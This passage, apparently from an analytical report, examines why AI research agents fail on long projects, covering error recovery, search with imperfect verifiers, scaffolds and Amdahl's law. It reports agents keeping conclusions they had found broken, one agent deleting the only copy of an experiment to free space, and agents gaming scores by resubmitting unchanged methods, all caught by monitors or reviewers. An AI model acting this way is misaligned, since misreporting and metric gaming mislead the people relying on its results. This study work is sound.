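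Self-conditioning affects full completion rates less than it seems to, because if nothing gets repaired, the first error has already made the project fail. Later errors still lower the step completion rate, and they make repair harder because the agent has several errors to find.

Deleting the history also reduced self-conditioning in the running-total task, but it has a cost in tasks where the history contains something useful. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that success fell faster with task length when models saw only a shortened history. (These were also artificial tasks, and the models were mostly small or old.)

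Most leading models now reason before they answer, so this form of self-conditioning may no longer be much of a problem. But a research project's history includes saved files as well as past answers. If an agent saves the wrong set of documents, reasoning afresh at each later step doesn't correct the saved set.

### Recovery after a first mistake

Natural errors are harder to study because someone has to find them. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first mistake in 2,518 agent runs, which included 1,851 terminal tasks, 565 repairs to real software and 102 analyses of biological data. A step counted as a mistake if it was wrong on the evidence available at the time and led away from any path to a solution. A run counted as recovered if the agent still solved the task.

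Agents recovered in 30.5% of the runs with a mistake and never detected the error in 38.5%. Most failures began with an error in reasoning or planning. Invalid actions were more common, but they usually resulted from an earlier error.

The 30.5% isn't an estimate of c, because a run may contain several errors and the agent has to overcome all of them. The figure also varies with the kind of work. Good feedback partly made up for poor self-monitoring in software repair, where agents rarely noticed their own mistakes but often recovered because failing tests and error messages exposed what they had missed. In the terminal tasks, agents noticed more of their mistakes, but this helped little because they had less useful feedback for repairing them and stayed stuck.

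A step was also 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous step was wrong. Some of this must come from differences between tasks. If agents made errors at 2% of steps in half the runs and 40% in the other half, and no error influenced the next step, the ratio would still be 2.3. The measured ratio of 11 to 14 excludes the biological analyses, the closest of the three to research, because annotators marked only the first mistake in each.

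People marked the mistakes, and the benchmarks' own tests determined whether a run succeeded, so the recovery rate doesn't depend on a judging model. The causes are less certain because a language model sorted the mistakes into types. A second model's labels matched the first's moderately well on the broad family (kappa 0.66) but poorly on the exact type (kappa 0.30).

Even the recovery rate has a weakness because the tests check only the outcome. In one run that passed, the agent ran out of disk space and deleted the only copy of a long experiment to make room.

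### Flaws that agents find and leave in the report

The largest study of errors in research projects themselves is Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*. They turned published papers into 100 tasks in seven scientific fields. For most tasks, the agent was told what was known before the paper and what puzzle remained, and had to plan a study, read the literature, run experiments, analyse them, write a report and review its own work. Eight combinations of model and scaffold each attempted every task once, giving 800 runs averaging 92 steps. The collection is called AutoResearchEval.

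Experts read complete runs and sorted the failures into 45 patterns, which they grouped under four causes. A judging agent then searched the code, data, logs and report of every run for these patterns and found about 16 per run.

| Cause | Example | Patterns | Share of all failures found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding and faithfulness | The report describes a method that the code doesn't contain | 12 | 31.0% |
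| Cognitive depth and adaptability | The agent finds a flaw and doesn't act on it | 13 | 27.6% |
| Integrity and alignment | The agent tests a method in a way that it can't fail | 13 | 33.5% |
| Engineering robustness | Programs crash or files go missing | 7 | 7.9% |

In the most common pattern, which appeared in 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a critical problem while reviewing its own work but reported the same conclusion anyway. In one run, it compared a simple method for forecasting a building's energy use with a neural network and found the simple method 22.4% better, but the network had barely learned anything. In its review, the agent called the baseline "almost certainly broken" and the headline finding "uninterpretable", yet it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% figure. Retraining the network would have taken little effort.

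In terms of the repair formula, these agents had a fair detection rate but a very low repair rate. The agents in the shadow evaluation responded to outside reviews in much the same way, adding caveats instead of running new experiments.

Fei and colleagues trace most of the failures to a missing "metacognitive loop", meaning the habit of comparing results with claims, revising what doesn't hold up and questioning the method. They attribute this deficit to the models because the same patterns appeared in all eight combinations of model and scaffold. This doesn't follow, since six of the eight used the same scaffold, no model ran in more than one scaffold, and every run followed the same stages, with the review at the end. An agent that finds a flaw then may have too little budget left to fix it. Fei and colleagues acknowledge that running out of resources may explain some of the patterns,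 and that they didn't test whether a different workflow would help.

The share of engineering failures is also small partly because only 7 of the 45 patterns in the classification concern engineering. Even so, it is about half of what it would be if failures were spread evenly across the patterns. One likely reason is that agents repair most crashes before a run ends.

The reliability of the 82.5% depends on the judging agent, which agreed well with experts on the 50 runs they had also labelled (kappa = 0.75). But Fei and colleagues don't report agreement for individual patterns, and they have less confidence in the group that includes this one, because it requires a judgement about what the agent being judged understood. The direction of the finding is credible because the flaw noted in the review and the unchanged conclusion are both in the text, but it is harder to judge whether the flaw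 was critical.

### Evidence that no agent used

Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems to see whether the agents could have known about their errors. Most of the tasks were questions that required searching the web or writing code. The error usually entered early, at a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the failure, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 31% of runs, but agents often responded by planning a different next action while keeping the false belief that had caused the problem.

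Restoring an earlier saved state would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In most of the others, the fault was in the plan or the instructions, so the agents would have repeated it.

No response in the 95 runs fully removed the error, but the study's design almost guarantees this result. The sample contains only failed runs, and for each one the annotator recorded the earliest error whose consequences reached the failure, so an error that agents had fully repaired couldn't be recorded. Agents did repair some errors. In 11 runs, the annotator placed the origin later than the step that people had previously marked as decisive, usually because the agents had fixed the marked error and then failed for another reason.

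Wang, Wen and colleagues used a Claude model as the annotator and have no measure of its agreement with people on their full set of labels. In the runs where they could compare the two, the step the model chose as the origin was within one step of the human-marked step 59% of the time. The share of runs with unused evidence is therefore a rough figure, and it does not measure how often agents use such evidence and succeed.

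### Better recovery and persistent silent errors

Some evidence suggests that agents have become good at recovering from errors. In the shadow evaluation, the agents kept repairing crashed machines. Wang, Wen and colleagues review an experiment in which Rubey and others corrupted a model's weights at random in 4,300 runs. The agents often completed the task anyway, at a higher cost. By contrast, after a failed edit, an early coding agent built on GPT-4 went on to make a successful one only 57% of the time.

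These are different tests, so comparing their results doesn't show how much recovery has improved. The results are consistent with the poor performance on silent errors, because most of the successful repairs began with a crash or another visible fault. The same review cites a test of agents in 2,250 desktop sessions where something had already gone wrong. The best agent recognised the problem in only 44% of cases. Adding a separate model to check for errors doesn't easily solve this. The best of six checkers that Rahman and colleagues tested found the first mistake in less than a third of long runs, and a checker may miss the same kinds of errors as the model it checks. A small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this task did better, so the skill seems learnable.

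As agents get better at fixing visible errors, more of the remaining errors are silent. Suppose an agent makes errors at 5% of the steps in a 50-step project, and four fifths of those errors are visible. If it repairs 95% of the visible errors and 10% of the silent ones, it finishes 58% of its projects, and more than four fifths of the surviving errors are silent. Repairing every visible error would raise the completion rate only to 64%, while repairing half the silent ones would raise it to 70%. A repair rate measured on software with good tests will therefore overstate how many errors the agent would repair in research where more of them are silent.

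## Research as repeated search rather than a fixed chain

The multiplicative model treats a project as a chain in which every step has to succeed, but much research is closer to a search. A team might try twenty ways of speeding up a training run, discard nineteen and publish the other one. This differs from repair because the team can abandon a failed attempt instead of fixing it.

### One success in many attempts

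If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^N

With a 10% success rate, 20 attempts produce at least one success 88% of the time. A system that finishes 38.8% of duplicates projects, as the multiplicative model predicts, would have at least one sound version among five attempts 91% of the time. (Both figures are too high if the attempts share errors.)

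But the formula only gives the chance that a good result exists somewhere in the pile. A *verifier*, which could be a test, a metric or a reviewing model, still has to find it. Suppose the verifier accepts 90% of good results and 10% of bad ones. Of 1,000 attempts, 100 are good and 900 are bad, so it accepts 90 good results and 90 bad ones, and only half of what it accepts is good. In general, if it accepts a share a of good results and a share b of bad ones, the good share of accepted results is

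pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

The table shows how often an agent ends up with a good result if it submits the first one that the verifier accepts.

| Attempts allowed | Perfect verifier | Verifier that accepts 90% of good and 10% of bad results |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27% | 22% |
| 10 | 65% | 43% |
| 20 | 88% | 49% |
| 100 | Over 99.9% | 50% |

With three attempts, the agent fails mainly because it often has nothing to submit. With 20, it nearly always has something, and the main problem is that the verifier accepts wrong results. Doubling the attempts to 40 would add one percentage point to the success rate, while cutting the verifier's false acceptance rate from 10% to 1% would raise it from 49% to 80%.

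The verifier has to be stricter when good results are rarer. At a success rate of 1%, only 8% of the results the same verifier accepts would be good. As a rough rule, a verifier can't be trusted unless its false acceptance rate is well below the success rate of the attempts.

Many search agents keep the highest-scoring result instead of the first acceptable one, and this creates a similar problem. If 150 methods are equally good and their scores contain random noise, the highest score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average.

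### How search agents work

AIDE, an agent for machine learning competitions, searches over Python scripts. Toledo, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025), in *AI Research Agents for Machine Learning*, describe its procedure:

1. A language model drafts several short plans, each with a script that trains and evaluates a predictive model.
2. The agent runs each script and records its validation score, measured on training data that the script sets aside.
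3. If a script crashed, the language model gets the error message and repairs it. Otherwise, it gets the script with the highest score and makes exactly one change, such as a new input feature.
4. The agent adds the new script to the tree as a branch of the old one, and repeats from step 2.
5. When time runs out, it submits the script with the highest validation score.

This is a greedy tree search, because the agent always builds on the best script so far. Sakana AI's AI Scientist-v2 extends tree search to a whole paper, from idea to manuscript.

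Evolutionary search keeps a population of programs and often builds on ones that aren't the current best. In AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms, a language model proposes changes to programs, an automatic evaluator scores the new versions, and a database stores them for later changes to build on. Smith (2026) reports in *The Little Scientist* that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution to about a fifth of more than 50 mathematical problems.

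The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch (2026) is simpler. A coding agent edits the program that trains a small language model, runs a short experiment, and keeps the edit if the validation loss falls.

All these designs except AI Scientist-v2 depend on a number that a program can compute after each attempt.

### Better proposals or better search

A search agent can fail because its proposals are poor, because it builds on the wrong ones, or because it submits the wrong one at the end. Toledo and colleagues separated these causes on 22 tasks from MLE-bench, a benchmark made from Kaggle competitions. An agent's score is the share of attempts that would have won a medal.

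Replacing AIDE's greedy search with more exploratory methods made almost no difference when its instructions for drafting, debugging and improving scripts stayed the same. Keeping the greedy search and rewriting the instructions, for example by asking for simple solutions first and showing the model only the most relevant earlier attempts, raised the medal rate from 39.8% to 45.5%. With the better instructions, the best exploratory method reached about 47%, a small further gain given how much results vary between runs.

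The computing environment mattered at least as much. The same agent, running o1-preview both times, won medals in 35.2% of attempts in the original benchmark results and 45.9% in Toledo and colleagues' environment. Someone comparing two search agents can therefore easily mistake reliable infrastructure for good research strategy.

The agents lost many medals because they didn't submit the best solutions they had found. If they had picked their submission by its score on the hidden test data, the medal rate would have risen by 9 to 13 percentage points. For the two exploratory methods, this would have matched an agent that used test scores throughout the search. Some of the gain is luck, because the same test data picks the submission and decides the medal. But submitting the three solutions with the best validation scores, and counting only the best of them, also gained about 10 points.

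### Noisy scores

Over a 24-hour run, AIDE's validation scores kept rising while its test results levelled off and then fell slightly. Toledo and colleagues blamed overfitting, meaning that the agent had adapted its solutions to the validation data.

Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026) tested another explanation in *AIRA2*. Earlier agents had scored their own scripts, often on different splits of the data, so a script could win because of a lucky split or a bug. The new agent's scripts train on 80% of the labelled data. A separate program scores every script on the same hidden 10% and uses the last 10% only for the final choice. The table gives the average percentile rank on the leaderboards of 30 Kaggle competitions.

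| Version of the agent | After 24 hours | After 72 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Full agent, eight GPUs | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents score their own scripts | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Eight GPUs, independent attempts | 64.0 | 65.2 |
| One GPU | 56.8 | 63.5 |

With hidden scoring, results kept improving for three days. Choosing the winner on the data that had guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data, so the agent had not overfitted much. This is good evidence that unreliable scoring caused the earlier decline. It doesn't show which fault in the scoring was responsible, because the new procedure made three changes at once: it fixed the split, hid the labels and stopped agents from reporting their own scores.

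### Independent attempts and shared results

The results in the table also test the best-of-many formula's assumption that the success rate is fixed across attempts. Eight workers that started afresh each time and never saw earlier solutions stopped improving after the first day or so, while workers that could build on each other's solutions kept improving. Sharing results raises the success rate of later attempts.

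Smith found much less benefit from building on earlier attempts when GLM-4.7 wrote programs to find recurring patterns in DNA. Ten versions of an agent each had 15 rounds to improve a program. Smith compared their results with the best of 15 programs that the same model wrote independently.

Seven of the ten versions did not beat the independent programs written from the simpler of two prompts. The most structured version had to write a hypothesis, predict its score and then explain any difference from the actual score. It averaged 0.794, below the 0.846 expected from 15 independent programs, and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The best version, which was given little more than the problem and its last attempt, averaged 0.890.

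But these scores came from a small proxy test. On 53 larger datasets, the best program from any of the ten versions scored 0.877, and the best independent program scored 0.876. In one run, the score on the larger datasets fell from 0.844 to 0.699 as the agent kept raising its proxy score.

Selection alone could do the same damage. In one collection of 114 independent programs, the program with the highest proxy score did badly on the larger datasets. As Smith drew more programs from that collection, the sample was more likely to include that program, so the expected quality of the program chosen by proxy score fell. A second collection had no such program, and drawing more programs from it kept helping.

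Smith concludes that automated research consists of sampling and recombining what a model already knows. One task and one model are too little evidence for that, particularly since researchers have published on finding patterns in DNA for three decades. The Kaggle competitions may reward a long series of small improvements, while a model can write a good pattern-finder in one attempt. Both studies indicate that a long search helps only if the metric is good.

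The best search strategy probably depends on the problem too. *FML-bench* (2026) compared six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks, and a simple greedy agent nearly matched the best tree search. Greedy search tended to do better where improvements were plentiful, and broader search where they were rare. An agent that switched to broader search when its results stopped improving beat all six.

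### Automated alignment researchers

The most ambitious of these searches addresses a real research problem. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 to train bad behaviour out of small language models. They worked on ten kinds, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with harmful requests. The work took place at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

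For each behaviour, other agents first write a literature survey. Five research agents then work in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposes a training method and describes it in a short paper before seeing any results. A monitoring model checks the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the benchmark. The agent trains the small model for about 30 minutes on one GPU, and a separate program scores it on three to five benchmarks. All five agents can see every result and reuse the code.

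The score is the geometric mean of the improvements on the benchmarks, so a method must improve every benchmark result to score above zero. A method is disqualified if it clearly damages the model's general abilities.

For all ten behaviours, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods worked on larger models too, up to 4.7 times the size.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with experience in AI safety, covering seven of the behaviours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea for all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of search. But the researchers submitted their ideas without seeing any results, whereas the agents' winner was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison, and note that taking the highest of many noisy scores inflates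 the agents' result.

The comparison is better evidence of the agents' ability to search than of their ability to propose methods. If they took the full 48 hours to try 150 methods, they tried about 20 before one outperformed the best human idea. Comparing the agents' first methods with the human ideas would test their proposals more fairly. Letting the people revise their ideas would make the comparison a fairer test of research.

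Some agents exploited the noise deliberately. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4%) and excluded all 39. In 26 of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. A search that rewarded such resubmissions would use its budget to rerun unchanged methods until one scored well by chance.

In another test, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best version scored 65% on an automated audit of its behaviour, while the released model scored 72%. The 65% is probably somewhat too high because the best version was chosen using the same audit.

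In the main experiments, people had already done much of the verifier's work by choosing the ten behaviours, validating the benchmarks and deciding how to combine the scores. This mattered because the improvement didn't generalise when the agents optimised a single benchmark. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training.

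### Work without a metric

Open-ended research often has no number to optimise, so reviewers judged AI Scientist-v2's papers instead. Kirgis and colleagues say that three of the papers entered blind review at a conference workshop and one scored above the acceptance threshold. They consider peer review a weak test because developers can submit many papers and report only the acceptances. If reviewers accept 10% of bad papers, a developer who submits 20 bad ones has an 88% chance (1 − 0.9^20) of at least one acceptance.

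The 10% figure is invented, but reviewers do make many inconsistent decisions. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, they disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. About half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if they had been reviewed again.

A good verifier isn't enough either. In the shadow evaluation, the agents' own reviewing models rightly never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. But the agents failed to backtrack, so they never produced a second serious attempt for a verifier to choose.

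Time and money also limit the number of attempts. Each method in the alignment experiments took half an hour on one GPU. An attempt at a shadow evaluation takes six days and costs up to $3,000 in model use, so twenty attempts in sequence would take four months and cost up to $60,000. When only a few attempts are possible, it helps to predict which ones are worth running. Suppose 10% of ideas are good and a researcher can discard half of the bad ones without testing them. The chance of at least one success in five attempts then rises from 41% to 63%. With 50 attempts, discarding bad ideas would hardly matter, because at least one success is almost certain anyway.

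Repeated search doesn't help when the metric itself is wrong, and a person may have to notice the problem. Before the comparison described above, Smith's agent spent 13 days on an artificial benchmark, with no accepted improvement in its last 49 runs. Smith then found that the benchmark was a poor guide to performance on real DNA, and that a software fault had been deleting the detailed feedback before the agent could read it. The agent soon made progress after Smith replaced the benchmark, repaired the feedback and rewrote the instructions.

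### Skills that gain and lose weight in a search

In a chain, failing at one skill ends the project, but in a search with cheap attempts and a reliable verifier, a failed attempt wastes only the time it took. Getting the code right the first time therefore matters less, though it still saves money. If the success rate per attempt halves from 10% to 5%, the chance of success in 20 attempts falls from 88% to 64%, and the agent needs about twice as many attempts to get back to 88%.

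A bug in one candidate usually makes that candidate lose the search, but a bug in the evaluation code can make a worthless candidate win and steer every later attempt towards it. Hambardzumyan and colleagues describe evaluation bugs that produced perfect validation scores regardless of the data. A single component score for coding doesn't separate skill at writing evaluations from skill at writing candidates.

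The choice of direction mattered surprisingly little in the alignment experiments. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well. With a good metric and 30-minute attempts, agents can abandon a poor starting point without losing much time. Direction should matter more when attempts take days, but we can't tell how much from this experiment.

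Judgement gains the most weight, and a component test can easily overstate it. The verifier in the first example classifies 90% of results correctly when the test contains equal numbers of good and bad ones. But in a search where only one attempt in ten is good, half of the results it accepts are wrong. A useful test would measure false acceptances and false rejections separately, on results the system itself produced, so that forecasters could calculate how the verifier would perform at the success rate of a real search.

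## Workflows that people build into the agent's scaffold

Someone who wants an agent to finish duplicates projects can build the joins between steps into the scaffold instead of waiting for a model that is good at joining them.

### Joining the steps from outside

A scaffold for the duplicates project could do this in four ways:

- Order of stages: it starts the training runs only after the filter has passed its test.
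- File formats: it makes the filter write line numbers, which the training script expects, and rejects anything else.
- Checks: it refuses to launch the experiment without a control of equal size.
- Stopping rules: it ends the project when every planned run has a result or the budget runs out.

In an earlier example, five joins that each worked 95% of the time lowered the end-to-end rate from 0.388 to 0.30. With the same model, a scaffold that made the joins work every time would bring the rate back to 0.388. If its checks also raised the success rate for design from 0.80 to 1.00, the end-to-end rate would be 0.485.

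If the next project compares two ways of adjusting a model's weights during training, the line numbers and the check for a control of equal size won't help, so the agent has to join the steps itself. The 0.485 was a score for the model and scaffold together on one kind of project, and it may mostly reflect that people had already worked out how to join the steps for that kind of project.

Research systems differ in how much people fix in advance.

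| System | What people fixed | What the agent decides |
|---|---|---|
| The first AI Scientist (2024) | The stages from idea to review, and code templates for the experiments | The idea and the changes to the template |
| AblateCell (2026) | The kind of question, the order of the work, and how to choose the next experiment | How to get the code running and what to change in it |
| Qiushi Engine (2026) | Three phases, a record for each step, and final checks | When to change phase and how to carry out the project |
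| A general coding agent with only a goal | The tools and the loop that runs them | Nearly everything else |

AI Scientist-v2 relied less on templates than the first version did. *ASI-Bench* cautions that a system can cover a whole workflow without being autonomous, because people may already have specified its objectives, methods or procedures.

### Guidance in the prompt

People can also put the workflow in the prompt. *ASI-Bench* contains 60 projects in 11 scientific fields. Each project has four prompts that differ in guidance but share the same data, required outputs and scoring. In one project, the agent must predict how a physical system will change. The fullest prompt gives the governing equation, its numerical form and the procedure for solving it. The second names only the type of equation and suitable numerical methods. The third gives only the goal and the observations, and the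 fourth adds irrelevant information.

| Guidance in the prompt | Average of 18 model and scaffold combinations | GPT-5.6 Sol, "ultra" setting | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 50.9 | 71.8 | 72.3 |
| Method only | 29.1 | 49.6 | 45.8 |
| Goal and data only | 26.6 | 51.6 | 40.7 |
| Goal, data and distractions | 27.0 | 50.4 | 42.4 |

These scores, measured by the benchmark's own developers, are averages out of 100 and don't show how many projects an agent completed. Nearly all of the loss occurs when the prompt leaves out the procedure. Naming the method adds only 2.5 points on average over giving only the goal. Agents used 6.9 million tokens per project when the prompt named the method, about 5.4 million when it gave only the goal, and 4.4 million when it gave the full procedure.

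The developers conclude that the main bottleneck is turning a method into a complete procedure. That is plausible, but the full prompts also specify parameter choices. If the reference results depend on those parameters, a competent scientist who made different but defensible choices would also lose points. Some of the 21.8-point fall may therefore come from losing hints about the expected answer.

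*CompMat-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in computational materials science, reduces this problem by design. Its shorter prompts leave out only the guidance on method that the grader doesn't check. It also links some of its 94 tasks into eight workflows of three or four stages, each available with full or reduced guidance. Researchers can therefore separate the effect of less guidance from that of a longer chain, although eight workflows is a small sample.

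General-purpose scaffolds affect the scores too. With full guidance, Kimi K2.7 scored 14.4 points higher in Claude Code than in Kimi Code, but when it was given only a goal, the difference was 4.1 points. Claude Code seems to have helped mainly with carrying out a procedure people had supplied. The newer Kimi K3's overall averages in the two scaffolds differed by less than a point.

### Removing parts of a scaffold

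In his DNA study, Smith tested a research workflow by comparing ten versions of his agent that included different parts of it. He registered the main comparisons on 22 August 2026, before running them. The full scaffold makes the agent write the hypotheses, predictions and explanations described in the previous section, and also keep notes on what causes what. The table gives the average best score over 15 rounds for seven of the versions.

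| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.794 |
| Overall score as the only feedback, without detailed results | 0.832 |
| No predictions | 0.843 |
| No notes on causes | 0.849 |
| No explanation of wrong predictions | 0.854 |
| None of the scientific-method steps | 0.846 |
| Only the problem, the test interface, the starting program and the last attempt | 0.890 |

Smith assumed that removing parts could not improve the score. He stopped the registered tests once they had no realistic chance of confirming this, and he labels the opposite result as a finding made after the fact. With ten runs per version, the study could reliably detect differences of about 0.063 or more. The gap between the full and minimal versions is well above that, but the gaps for single parts are below it.

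If each step were harmful on its own, removing all of them should have helped more than removing one, but it didn't. The steps may be harmful only in combination, perhaps because they fill the model's context. The full version's score may also be low partly by chance, because its runs varied more than any other version's.

The predictions seem to have been of little use. The score fell inside the agent's predicted range only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version, and the agents didn't get better at predicting as a run went on.

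All ten versions used the same benchmark, the same limit on rounds, and a validator that the agent couldn't alter. Smith removed instructions about how to reason and, in some versions, detailed feedback, but kept the parts that connect each attempt to its test. The results support dropping elaborate reasoning steps from this kind of search, but they don't show that an agent can do without fixed interfaces and checks.

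The same limit applies to *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a research loop for training a simulated four-legged robot to avoid obstacles. Before each experiment, an agent records a prediction and the result that would refute it, and no agent can change that record once the experiment has run. Another agent checks the code against a list of fixed conditions, such as the robot's sensors and the final test.

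Zhang and colleagues ran the loop with and without an "oracle", a component that stores one researcher's preferences and helps choose the next experiment. Both versions refuted about three quarters of their own hypotheses, and the version without the oracle produced the best trained policy. An earlier, simpler loop had drifted towards small refinements of its best design, and Zhang and colleagues credit the new loop's structure with preventing this. They may be right, but comparing the two versions doesn't test this explanation, because both have that structure.

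### Qiushi Engine

Qiushi Engine's own team produced both the 81.6% average and the 4 complete projects out of 40 on AstaBench's hard projects. The team ran the system through a web interface, chose one of four modes for each project, and graded the results with AstaBench's official scorer. Average scores in the three main modes were within about a point of each other, so the choice of mode probably mattered little.

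Li and colleagues describe a three-phase workflow in which the agent explores the task, runs the experiments and writes them up. It can return to an earlier phase. Each step ends with a summary of the reasoning and a structured handoff that names the next task. In the last phase, the agent packages the report, code and output files in the format required for scoring, and checks the report's claims against the code and results. These checks are good practice in any research project, but they also match AstaBench's judging criteria exactly.

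Each project description in the benchmark also specifies the hypothesis, variables, comparison groups, baselines and measurements, so much of the question and design stages is done before the agent starts.

The workflow probably contributed a lot to the score. Qiushi Engine used a preview of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model that averaged only 25.0 on *ASI-Bench* in Claude Code. Qiushi Engine still beat the next entry on AstaBench's hard set, Claude Opus 4.7 in Ai2's ReAct scaffold, by 16 points. However, it had its own tools and computing environment, and Li and colleagues warn that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of any one part. Isolating the workflow's effect would require running the same DeepSeek model in a plain scaffold with the same tools.

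Its stopping rules could let a project end too early or run too long. One project ended after 13 steps with only 6 of 12 items met. Another reached its step limit during the final checks, although the agent had already met every item.

### AblateCell

In *AblateCell*, Xia, Yao and colleagues (2026) automated a much narrower kind of project. Their system takes a published program that predicts how cells respond to genetic changes, reproduces its results, then removes or alters parts of the program to find out which ones matter.

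A planning agent first writes instructions, drawing on a knowledge base made from papers and code in the field. A coding agent follows them and fixes errors until the original program works. A search algorithm then chooses which part to change next, favouring parts that have had large effects or that it has rarely tried. Each altered program runs in its own workspace so the experiments don't interfere.

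Xia and colleagues report an end-to-end success rate of 88.9%. They multiplied the success rates of the two stages for each program, then averaged the results across the three programs. The figure is therefore a calculated estimate, not an observed full completion rate or an average rubric score.

| Program | Reproducing the results | Testing the parts | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioLORD | 100% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
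| GEARS | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| CPA | 88.9% | 84.0% | 74.8% |

The calculation assumes that failures in the two stages are independent, but the assumption matters little when the rates are so high. If the stage rates carry over to whole projects, the average lies between 88% and 92% however the failures are related.

A more important limitation is that a task counts as successful if it finishes without human help, whether or not its conclusion is right. When Xia and colleagues tested the conclusions separately, the system identified 93.3% of the parts that experts had ranked among each program's five most important.

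In Xia and colleagues' own tests, two general coding agents had end-to-end rates of 9.7% and 33.3%, calculated the same way. Six human experts reached 59.0%, but they worked without reference materials and had two hours and at most five debugging attempts per task. Researchers under ordinary working conditions would probably do better.

Removing parts of this scaffold did serious damage:

| Version | End-to-end success | Important parts identified |
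|---|---|---|
| Full system | 88.9% | 93.3% |
| No separate planner | 65.4% | 89.7% |
| No knowledge base | 70.2% | 70.0% |
| Random choice of experiments | 88.1% | 53.3% |
| No separate workspaces | 88.9% | 93.3% |

(Without separate workspaces, the system took 79 minutes instead of 45.)

AblateCell's results are compatible with Smith's because the two scaffolds supply different things. AblateCell's knowledge base gives the agent information about unfamiliar code and data, and its search algorithm makes a decision that the agent would otherwise have to make. Most of the steps that Smith removed were only instructions for organising the agent's reasoning.

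AblateCell also worked almost as well with GPT-4o-mini, a small and much weaker model from 2024. It identified 86.7% of the important parts, compared with about 93% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Since changing the model made so little difference, the scaffold probably handles much of the integration.

### A laboratory or a crutch

One view is that scaffolds are a lasting part of a research system. Scientists also rely on protocols, instruments and colleagues who check their results, and nobody discounts this support when judging what a scientist can do. A company that runs thousands of similar projects may not care whether the model could have connected the steps without the scaffold. *ASI-Bench* makes the related point that progress may depend as much on improving the surrounding system as on building larger models.

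The analogy works well for tools and checks but less well for the workflow as a whole. Scientists revise their own protocols when they take up a new kind of question, but people usually revise an agent's scaffold for it. Smith estimates his framework would need about two weeks of searching and 100 million tokens in a new field. That estimate excludes repairs like those he had to make on the DNA problem, which took four weeks.

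The other view is that scaffolds compensate for weaknesses in current models and will become unnecessary as models improve. AI Scientist-v2's move away from templates and the success of Smith's minimal version both fit this view. If it is right, newer models should keep more of their *ASI-Bench* score than older ones when the prompt gives only the goal and data.

| Older model → newer model | Share of the fully guided score kept |
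|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 → GPT-5.6 Sol, same reasoning setting | 51% → 65% |
| Kimi K2.7 → Kimi K3, in Claude Code | 44% → 50% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 → Claude Opus 5 | 60% → 56% |
| GLM-5.2 → GLM-5.3 | 56% → 52% |

Two families became less dependent on guidance and two became slightly more dependent, though the figure for Claude Opus 5 comes from a single run. All the newer models scored higher than the older ones when given only a goal, but Kimi K3, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 gained at least as many points with the full procedure. Better models can therefore do more without a workflow and still benefit from one.

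A direct test of whether a workflow helps with research in general would freeze one built for a single kind of project and compare it with the same model in a plain scaffold on kinds its builders hadn't seen. For example, the workflow might finish 60% of familiar projects and the plain scaffold 30%. If the plain scaffold also finishes 30% of the new projects and the workflow still finishes about 60%, the workflow supplies something general, as a good laboratory does. If both finish 30% of the new projects, its builders had worked out how to combine the component skills only for the original kind.

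Neither Qiushi Engine nor AblateCell has provided this evidence. Qiushi Engine's 40 projects cover many topics, but all are in language processing and machine learning and are described in the same form. Xia and colleagues leave other biological tasks, with less prior knowledge supplied, to future work.

Testers could repeat the test with successive models to see whether the plain scaffold catches up, as the crutch view predicts. They could also let the agent rewrite the workflow for each new kind of project. If the agent's version restored the 60% rate without human help, people would no longer be supplying the integration. Distinguishing 60% from 30% takes only about 40 projects per condition, the size of AstaBench's hard set.

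## How much research speeds up when only some components improve

A better model or workflow can make some stages of a project much faster and leave the others as slow as before.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose the duplicates project takes a researcher 40 hours, including 8 hours of waiting for training runs, and an AI system makes everything except the waiting ten times as fast. The other 32 hours shrink to 3.2, so the project takes 11.2 hours in total, about 3.6 times as fast as before.

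In general, if a share f of the original time becomes g times as fast, the new time is (1 − f) + f/g of the old one, so

speedup = 1 / [(1 − f) + f/g]

This is *Amdahl's law*, which computer engineers use to calculate how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. Here f is 0.8 and g is 10. As g grows, the speedup approaches 1/(1 − f), which is 5, because the part of the project that doesn't improve still takes 8 hours.

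If the other work becomes 100 times as fast instead of 10, the overall speedup rises only from 3.6 to 4.8. Halving the wait raises it from 3.6 to 5.6, because waiting now takes up 71% of the project's time. Before the AI system arrived, halving the wait would have saved only a tenth of the project's time.

The calculation assumes that the faster work is equally good. If the faster work halves the chance of a sound result, and the researcher notices each failure and starts again, the researcher completes sound projects only 1.8 times as fast.

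### Moving people and money to the slow steps

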